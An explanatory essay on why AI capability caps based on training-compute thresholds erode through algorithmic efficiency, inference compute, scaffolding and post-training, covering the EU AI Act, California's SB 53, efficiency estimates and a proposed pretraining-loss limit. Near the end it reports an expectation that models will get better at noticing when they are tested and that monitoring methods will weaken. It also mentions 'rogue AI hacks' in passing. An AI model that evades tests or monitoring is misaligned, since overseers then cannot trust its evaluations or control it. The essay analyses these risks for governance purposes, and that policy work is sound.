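# How AI capability caps erode through better algorithms, inference compute, scaffolding and fine-tuning

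## What a capability cap is and why it can erode

A capability cap, or ceiling, is a rule that no artificial intelligence (AI) system may exceed a stated level of ability. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers argued for a cap at about the level of a trusted human expert. Developers would stop there rather than build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms even large organizations of people at nearly all intellectual work.

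Because capability is hard to measure, most plans for a cap limit something that is fairly easy to count, usually the computation used in training. This is a proxy limit, a substitute for the limit on capability that supporters actually want. The cap erodes when capability rises while the measured quantity stays the same, and this can take AI systems past the intended ceiling.

The way developers build these systems explains how this can happen. A modern AI system is built around a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict text repeatedly and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Further training on chosen examples and tasks produces the finished model, and each use of the model takes more computation. Researchers count training computation ("compute") in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. In *Keep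 the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) put the leading models of early 2025 at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, matching that would take around a billion years. Training on this scale needs large numbers of specialized chips, which very few manufacturers make, so people who want a cap tend to propose limiting compute first.

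### The case for stopping at expert level

Aguirre's essay also argues at length that governments should block AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts, and anything beyond them. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the meeting point of these three properties. A system with only one or two of them can remain a tool, though some such tools would need a lot of managing.

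Aguirre draws the line near human ability because he thinks people could lose control of anything far beyond it. Societies already manage, more or less, to govern many clever, self-directed people, so expert-level AI might be manageable in the same sense, though very disruptive. He thinks superintelligence would not be, and compares the problem to that of a chief executive whose entire staff works at a hundred times the executive's speed. He also doubts that development would level off at human ability unless someone imposed a stop, because developers compete with each other, users are under pressure to keep up, and an AGI could work on its own successors.

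In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that a stop would preserve nearly everything people want from AI. Narrow systems that beat humans at single tasks would stay legal, as would general question-answering systems that take no action of their own and general systems at human level. Doctors and physicists would get better tools. He concedes that cures for some diseases would come later and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that humanity can still build superintelligence after waiting, whereas it may not survive building it badly. This argument depends on the cap holding during the wait, which is one reason erosion matters so much to his case.

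*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also includes a halt at expert level, but as a stage on the way to superintelligence. Thomas Larsen and five co-authors recommend what they call Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained the halt in a late July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the mid-2030s of the scenario, developers stop completely when they reach "top-expert-dominating AI", which is as good as a top human expert at basically every profession but not substantially better.

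The halt gives researchers time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Kokotajlo suspects that human researchers alone could not finish that work in a decade. A billion honest, human-level AIs, thinking at a hundred times human speed, might finish it in a few years. Meanwhile, companies in other countries catch up, so that no single firm or government controls the only advanced AI. If alignment stays unsolved, the halt can continue indefinitely. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

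Plan A sets a higher ceiling than Aguirre does. It stops at autonomous systems that match top experts in every profession, which is more or less what Aguirre calls full AGI and wants to prevent.

By October 2026 the idea had reached people closer to the industry. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported from The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, nonprofit leaders and officials. Multiple speakers there said it may be necessary to limit how intelligent a future system can become. The speakers gave few details, and the sessions' ground rules kept Newton from naming them, so the report is evidence that the idea is circulating among insiders but gives little indication of how many hold it. Newton listed some possible limits: restrictions on using the best models for AI research, on a system's compute, on the number of copies it may run, or on releasing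 models above some level. Enforcing any of them would take powers that do not yet exist, and the US government was opposed. On 30 November, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had since called for agreed limits too.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that restraint could do harm in practice. He finds the basic argument for it strong: safety work takes time, and without a way to slow down there may not be enough time. But international controls could concentrate power in whoever runs them, or cede ground to authoritarian governments. They could also build up an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that arrives all at once when the restraint ends.

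### Why expert level is hard to define

Aguirre thinks "human level" is a poor term. People differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, and a machine's mix of strengths need not resemble any person's. Published definitions also set different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a standard well below expert level. Aguirre's full AGI has to match top experts at essentially everything, which he points out no human does.

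*Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates where groups of people fall on a scale that compares AI models by their results on technical and scientific benchmarks. An average person scores 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, a domain expert 2.54, a committee of such experts 2.97 and a top performer 4.53. The gap between expert and top performer is as large as the gap between average person and expert. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model since overtaken by newer ones, scored 2.81. On that scale, models had already passed a cap at "domain expert" in 2025, but the best model was still well below a cap at "top performer".

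Uneven abilities make this worse, because a system can be far beyond experts in some fields and below them in others. A rule based on a system's best skill would ban chess programs, which surpassed human experts decades ago. If the rule used the worst skill instead, a system could be superhuman at almost everything and still be legal because of one weakness. An average hides both problems, and somebody has to choose the weights.

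A cap on the skill of each copy of an AI system does not limit how fast the copies run or how many there are. Aguirre points out that an AI system with the same skill as a human competitor does not tire, runs faster on more hardware, and can be copied along with everything it has learned. Kokotajlo expects a population of expert-level AIs to double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can produce chips and robots. In *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, even though no system exceeds the best humans. Aguirre's picture of the overwhelmed chief executive depends only on speed, so it also applies to a company of fast expert-level AIs. Partly for this reason, Aguirre would also restrict how fast a system may run, and governments in the Plan A scenario hold growth to about one doubling a year by rationing compute and robots.

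### Why caps act through proxies

A capability cap can erode only if what it measures differs from what it is meant to limit, which is the capability of AI systems as people actually use them. If regulators could measure that capability accurately and continuously, the cap would not erode. A better algorithm or new software might still lift a system over the limit, but regulators would detect the change and the system would be in breach. Proxy limits can erode because they restrict an input, and capability can rise while that input stays the same. One-time tests can erode because they measure a model's performance before release, with the tools and computing budget the testers gave it, and these can change afterwards.

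Proxies still have advantages. Aguirre writes that limiting the abilities of complex, unpredictable software worldwide looks virtually impossible, whereas auditors can count compute with little ambiguity. A compute limit also applies before training starts, while nobody can test a system until it exists. By then the company has spent heavily on it and is under strong pressure to use it, and someone might steal it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue more generally that a policy that slows AI has to reduce some input to development or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. Regulators who are worried about ability therefore still end up acting on inputs.

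Rules can also use proxies other than total compute. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI companies could be required to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Alternatively, companies could be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training about nine months earlier. They call these rules imperfect proxies for risk, which is what they actually want to limit. To correct the compute shares, they propose that government track capability on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, and adjust the shares as the score changes. That seems the right direction, although the correction depends on how well the index measures capability. Companies can tune their models to known tests,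 so Lifland and colleagues want some of the tests to be private.

### The four channels of erosion

Capability gets past a proxy limit or a one-time test through four channels.

- Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computation yields. Better training methods and better data raise it, so that a new model reaches an old model's ability with fewer FLOP.
- Inference compute is the computation that a finished model uses when it runs. More of it allows longer reasoning, or many attempts at the same problem, with no change to the weights.
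- Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, plans or other copies to work with. It too leaves the weights alone.
- Post-training is any training after pretraining, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. It changes the weights without a new pretraining run.

In practice, developers combine these methods. Aguirre describes how the reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, learned in post-training to write out long chains of reasoning and then used far more inference compute on each question.

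Different channels threaten different rules. Algorithmic efficiency improves the next model, so it undermines a limit on training compute but not a rule that freezes the models already in use. Scaffolding and inference compute can make a frozen model stronger. Kokotajlo says this in the interview, though his point is about economics. If AI progress stopped today, he would still expect twenty years of change on the scale of the internet with only today's models, partly because nobody has begun to explore the scaffolding that people could build on them.

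Researchers compare such different improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 40% on a test by itself and 60% with a good scaffold. If plain models of the same family reach 60% only with ten times the training compute, the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on that test. On another test, the same scaffold might have a gain of only 2, or no gain at all. For some tasks the gain is undefined, because no amount of training would let a model without internet access look up this morning's share prices.

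### Erosion inside and outside the cap

An approved system can get stronger while staying inside the cap, or a developer can train a better successor within the same limit. Everyone involved may be following the rules. The remedies are fairly direct, at least on paper. Regulators could test systems again, count inference compute as well as training compute, and lower the limit.

A cap can fail when someone outside it reaches the forbidden level on hardware that no inspector monitors, and a stricter limit on the approved companies does not prevent this. According to Carlsmith, evading the cap gets easier with time because algorithmic research is much harder to detect and prevent than the use of large amounts of compute. Better algorithms make any compute that escapes the controls more potent, at least for those with access to the best methods.

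According to the summary of the Kokotajlo interview, an estimated 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare to each other, and a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is reassuring as long as the open projects keep advancing. Under a complete halt, a hidden project would only have to reach the level where the open projects stopped, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed to get there every year. Plan A also has the open projects publish their research, which makes cheating by declared projects easier to notice but lets undeclared projects use the published methods.

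### How long a fixed limit lasts

To calculate how long it will take for a compute limit to fail, let C be the training compute needed to reach the forbidden level of ability with today's methods, and let L be the legal limit. The margin is M = C / L. If M = 100, a developer at the limit has a hundredth of the compute needed to reach that level.

Two things close the gap. Algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year, so after t years the forbidden level takes only C / g^t. Meanwhile inference compute, scaffolding and post-training make a model perform as if it had k times its actual training compute, where k is their combined compute-equivalent gain. A training run at the limit is then worth kL. The breach comes at the time T when the two amounts are equal:

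kL = C / g^T

Dividing by L and rearranging gives g^T = M / k, and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(M/k) / ln(g)

| Yearly efficiency factor g | M = 100, k = 1 | M = 100, k = 10 | M = 1,000, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year | 3.0 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

Estimates of g vary widely. Aguirre cites a factor of 2.5 a year for image recognition, and at that rate a hundredfold margin would last about five years. He concludes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved that fast.

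The time a limit lasts grows only with the logarithm of its margin, M. Making the limit ten times stricter therefore adds only 2.1 years at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 60. A compute-equivalent gain, k, of 10 shortens that time by the same amount. If k is as large as M, the limit has already failed on the day it takes effect.

The same formula applies to a hidden project if L is the largest training run that could escape detection. The project's compute also grows, because chips get cheaper. Aguirre cites a historical fall of about 30% a year in the cost of a given performance, so a fixed budget buys roughly 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. With M = 100, k = 1 and g = 3, this growth shortens the time from 4.2 years to 3.2.

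The formula assumes that g and k stay constant. If AI takes over more of the research, g could rise and the real time would be shorter. If a cap leaves researchers with little compute for experiments, g could fall. People also keep finding better scaffolds, which raises k. If k started at 1 and doubled every year, the 4.2 years would become 2.6. Some estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include gains from post-training, so the formula may count those gains twice. Using a single g and a single k also treats ability as one quantity, but a system may pass the ceiling in programming years before it does so in medicine.

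M is probably the least reliable input, because nobody knows how much compute the forbidden level takes until somebody has reached it. At g = 3, a tenfold error in M shifts the answer by 2.1 years, half of the 4.2 years in the first row.

Finally, the formula holds only if the limit stays fixed. Regulators could preserve the margin by dividing the limit by g every year. At g = 3, the legal maximum would fall to 1/81 of its original level after four years. Aguirre thinks the limit may have to be lowered, and he expects faster hardware to bring ever smaller clusters, even single chips, under the rules. He also accepts that the amount of computation may eventually become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate risk or capability directly.

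## Training-compute thresholds in law and the falling cost of capability

How long a compute limit stays effective depends mainly on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. The European Union and California have both set training-compute thresholds in law to identify the most capable models, though neither caps training compute. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Both numbers are more than a year old, so they can be compared with what developers have done since.

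### What each line triggers

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). It may still train and sell the model. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if other evidence shows comparable ability, so the threshold serves as a shortcut for judging capability.

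SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, they must publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for these documents, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

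The public loses a report when a model falls below California's training-compute threshold, but when a model slips under a capability cap, somebody has built what the cap was supposed to prevent. A threshold that is good enough for California's law may therefore be far too loose for a cap.

The EU figure was still 10^25 when Ansari reviewed it in April 2026, and California's was still 10^26 in early December.

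### Compute added after the first training run

Both laws count more than pretraining compute. The AI Act counts all computation used to raise a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

Counting compute gets harder when one company modifies another company's model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the company making the changes becomes the legal provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Someone who starts from a model trained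 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore add almost 10^25 FLOP of further training before becoming a provider. Fine-tuning usually stays below this limit because it takes a small fraction of the compute that pretraining does.

California's law has a similar gap. The definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A startup that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses 10^24 FLOP to modify it has not itself used enough to meet the threshold.

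Neither law counts inference compute. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to inference-time reasoning.

### Claude models below the California line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, some of them much less, and that these include models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. He thinks much of the recent improvement has come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported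 his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The figure apparently covers post-training as well as pretraining, according to LessWrong user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). If it covered only pretraining, a long reinforcement learning run could have pushed some of these models over the threshold. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26.

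Under SB 53, one model above the training-compute threshold of 10^26 is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a report on release applies only to frontier models, and a Claude model below the threshold isn't one, however capable it is. McCandlish says that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. In September, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack by OpenAI's AI either. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake.

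When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the law's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently. That expectation makes the proposal more credible than the usual corporate advice on thresholds, although he has no access to the competitors' figures.

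Other developers do seem to use more compute. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the highest estimate for any model. So leading developers may differ about tenfold in the compute they use for a frontier model in the same year. About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models. Ansari finds that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent way to check them.

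Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a stronger claim on the same day. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier from now on without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, provided AI keeps making research more productive. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. If he is right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run would hardly slow the leading companies.

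### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from models for which they know the training compute, the release date and some measure of performance. They estimate how much less compute later models needed to perform as well as earlier ones.

A review in Epoch AI's newsletter describes two ways to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given performance falls. One is to pick a level of performance, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them, whose slope gives the yearly fall. Because each line may rest on only a few models, the results can be absurd, in one case 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit a single equation to all the models, with performance depending on compute and date, and solve it for the compute that keeps performance constant.

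*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and co-authors, is the source of the often-quoted figure of about threefold algorithmic progress a year. It used an equation to relate how well hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text to their size, training data and date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives the total progress over the period as 22,000-fold, an average of 2.5 times a year.

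The 2024 analysis assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that they clearly do not, and that this could bias the result badly. In the Epoch AI review, an author who worked on the original paper accepts that growth could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated. Differences between developers can be large. According to a LessWrong comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, Gopher, a model from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 used to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Gopher's paper describes no algorithm that obviously explains the difference.

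Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance on tests of ability instead of text prediction. Most tests are useful only for a year or two before models get nearly everything right. So they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score depends on the difference:

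score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steep the curve is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale.

They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, F, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For constant capability, ln F therefore has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

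This result is very sensitive to k. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate was 9 when the analysis included only the models with the best algorithms for their date, whether or not those models were the most capable.

The highest estimate comes from a LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. One critic in the comments agreed that 3× per year was too low but thought 60× was too high, because developers tune later models to the benchmarks and because test questions leak into the training data. Later models also reason for longer when they answer, so extra inference compute may account for some of the apparent saving in training compute.

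### Gains that depend on scale

All of these methods infer progress from finished models. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, they could explain less than 100-fold of the supposed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

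They found that most of the rest came from savings that grow with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. The gain from a new method therefore depends on the amount of compute. If the gain is f(C) at compute C, the new method needs only C / f(C) to match the old one, and for the Transformer f(C) keeps rising as C grows.

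Two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the explained gains, measured in logarithms: the switch to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and data (Chinchilla scaling). The Epoch AI review calculates that the results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP. It also warns that this figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

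*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each word, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If developers adopt the design and then keep increasing their compute each year, researchers will measure rising efficiency even with no new inventions.

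This makes a compute cap more durable, because the cap stops that increase in compute. Developers' existing methods would keep giving the same saving at the legal limit, and only new methods, better data and better post-training would erode the cap.

Better data alone may substantially weaken a compute threshold. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired the public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year and trained models on the combinations. With compute fixed at 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. The evidence is again limited by scale, since 10^19 FLOP is one ten-millionth of California's threshold. Public datasets may also be worse than companies' private ones.

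| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scale, frontier models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | about 2.2× |
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes at 10^19 FLOP | about 1.9× |
| Epoch AI review | Best guess, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) |
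| *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* | Matching earlier models | 60× |

### Which rate matters for a cap

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. The low estimates leave out post-training, and most come from small models or from text prediction. The high estimates include everything that makes a later model cheaper, and some changes that only make it look better on tests.

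Setting a cap for approved developers requires an estimate of the yearly rate of progress at the legal compute limit, counting every source of improvement. The closest available figure is the Epoch AI review's guess of 10 times a year, though the review describes the underlying evidence as shoddy. The small-scale experiments suggest that progress at constant compute could be much slower. Under the breach-time formula, a hundredfold margin lasts about seven years at 1.9 times a year, compared with two years at 10 times a year. But developments in 2026 fit the faster rates better. Anthropic kept advancing the frontier with runs that were mostly below 10^26 FLOP, and the Epoch AI review notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. I would be surprised if the true rate for a leading company were as low as 2 times a year.

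The figure of 60 is a catch-up rate, and such rates are probably too high for the first breach of a cap. Developers who catch up can train on the outputs of stronger models, and they know from those models which approaches work. If a cap holds, no model has reached the forbidden level, so developers have none to learn from. Catch-up rates are a better guide to how quickly an ability spreads once somebody has it.

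### More capability for some, cheaper capability for others

When efficiency improves, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a more capable model, and developers with smaller budgets can train models they previously could not.

Ho and colleagues estimated the size of the first effect. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With training compute held constant, they estimate that algorithmic progress alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, more than half that rate. A gain as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would then take a little under two years. Their full range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year implies from about one year to more than five.

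The second effect is that a cap has to restrain more people. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 in two years. Epoch AI reported on its *Data Insights* page in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The effect is somewhat weaker if the largest savings appear only in very large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, because companies with the most compute then benefit more than small ones.

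McCandlish's disclosure started an argument about what it means for international agreements such as Plan A, under which the open projects publish their algorithms. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to use those algorithms dangerously, or already are. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods found since then cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 (both figures are guesses), matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and a stronger model would take more.

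### Can legislators keep the number up to date?

Thresholds are reasonable as a simple first filter. Compute is easy to count, and Ansari notes that large training runs are detectable and that governments can restrict access to advanced chips. A threshold also exempts thousands of smaller developers. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. A rough number is enough for that purpose, as long as someone corrects it when it no longer identifies the right models.

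People disagree about whether to raise or lower compute thresholds. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), treats this widening scope as the reason for California's yearly review. In Europe, Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, as Ansari reports. Anthropic wants California to lower its threshold to 10^25 because highly capable models now fall below the current one. Raising the threshold as compute grows would keep the law limited to the largest projects, but a capability cap is meant to cover a fixed level of danger, so its threshold should fall as efficiency improves.

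California's procedure for updating its law is slow. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators removed that power and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first set is due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), 15 months after the law passed. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 4-fold if it falls 3-fold a year, and about 18-fold if it falls 10-fold a year.

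The Legislature then has to pass a new law. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so a change passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028. By then the compute needed to reach a given capability would have fallen about 12-fold since September 2025, even at the slower rate. The tenfold cut that Anthropic recommends would roughly restore the threshold to its original strength. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 10 a year, the state would have to cut the threshold almost 180-fold.

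Europe can, in principle, move faster. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states can block it. The article mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason for a change. But it has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, so each change needs a decision, and companies near the threshold will lobby over it.

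Lowering the threshold also brings in more developers. SB 53 limits the burden by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's proposal also concerns large developers. This makes sense for a disclosure law because small companies can't easily afford the paperwork. A cap could not exempt companies with low revenue, because a well-funded laboratory with no sales can also train a dangerous model. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, not only the size of single training runs.

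## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss and the gains it misses

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a limit on pretraining loss, which is how badly a freshly pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Better training algorithms lower the loss, so this limit would track ability more closely than a limit on FLOP, which ignores those improvements. But it wouldn't account for what developers add after pretraining, which in some years has been most of the progress.

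### How loss works

A language model works through text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

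loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, and a probability of 1 adds nothing.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Four IBM researchers introduced it in 1977 to measure how hard a speech recognition task is, according to 字母榜's *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026). A model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between at each step, so a loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 2.7 options and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1. This small difference compounds with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the real text a probability about ten billion times higher.

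Suppose a new algorithm reaches the same loss with a third of the compute. A developer under a compute limit can still train up to the limit and get a better model, but a developer under a loss limit reaches the limit sooner and has to stop. Under a loss limit, then, the part of g in the breach-time formula that comes from better pretraining doesn't help a developer who obeys the cap. It still helps everyone else, because reaching or passing the limit takes less compute every year.

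The main argument for limiting loss instead of compute is that better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Speaking personally, the employee called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", because so much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic opposes a limit based on loss alone but agrees on this point. According to 机器之心, he thinks algorithms have improved so much that loss now reflects a model's ability far better than total training compute does.

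### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by loss and use loss in shared safety standards. He thinks most of the techniques developers use only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on an enormous amount of data. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. He therefore treats progress in compression as the key to understanding progress in AI.

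He also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, figures that AI companies normally keep secret. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models developed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once their loss fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year before solutions began to appear one after another in the staff's Slack threads, at a loss of about 0.76.

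Pachocki expects more such changes between about 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what the new abilities will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are in a test, and the main methods of checking their behaviour to get worse. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out. Further limits would follow, so the proposal is for a series of checkpoints, though the first could act as a ceiling until someone meets the milestone.

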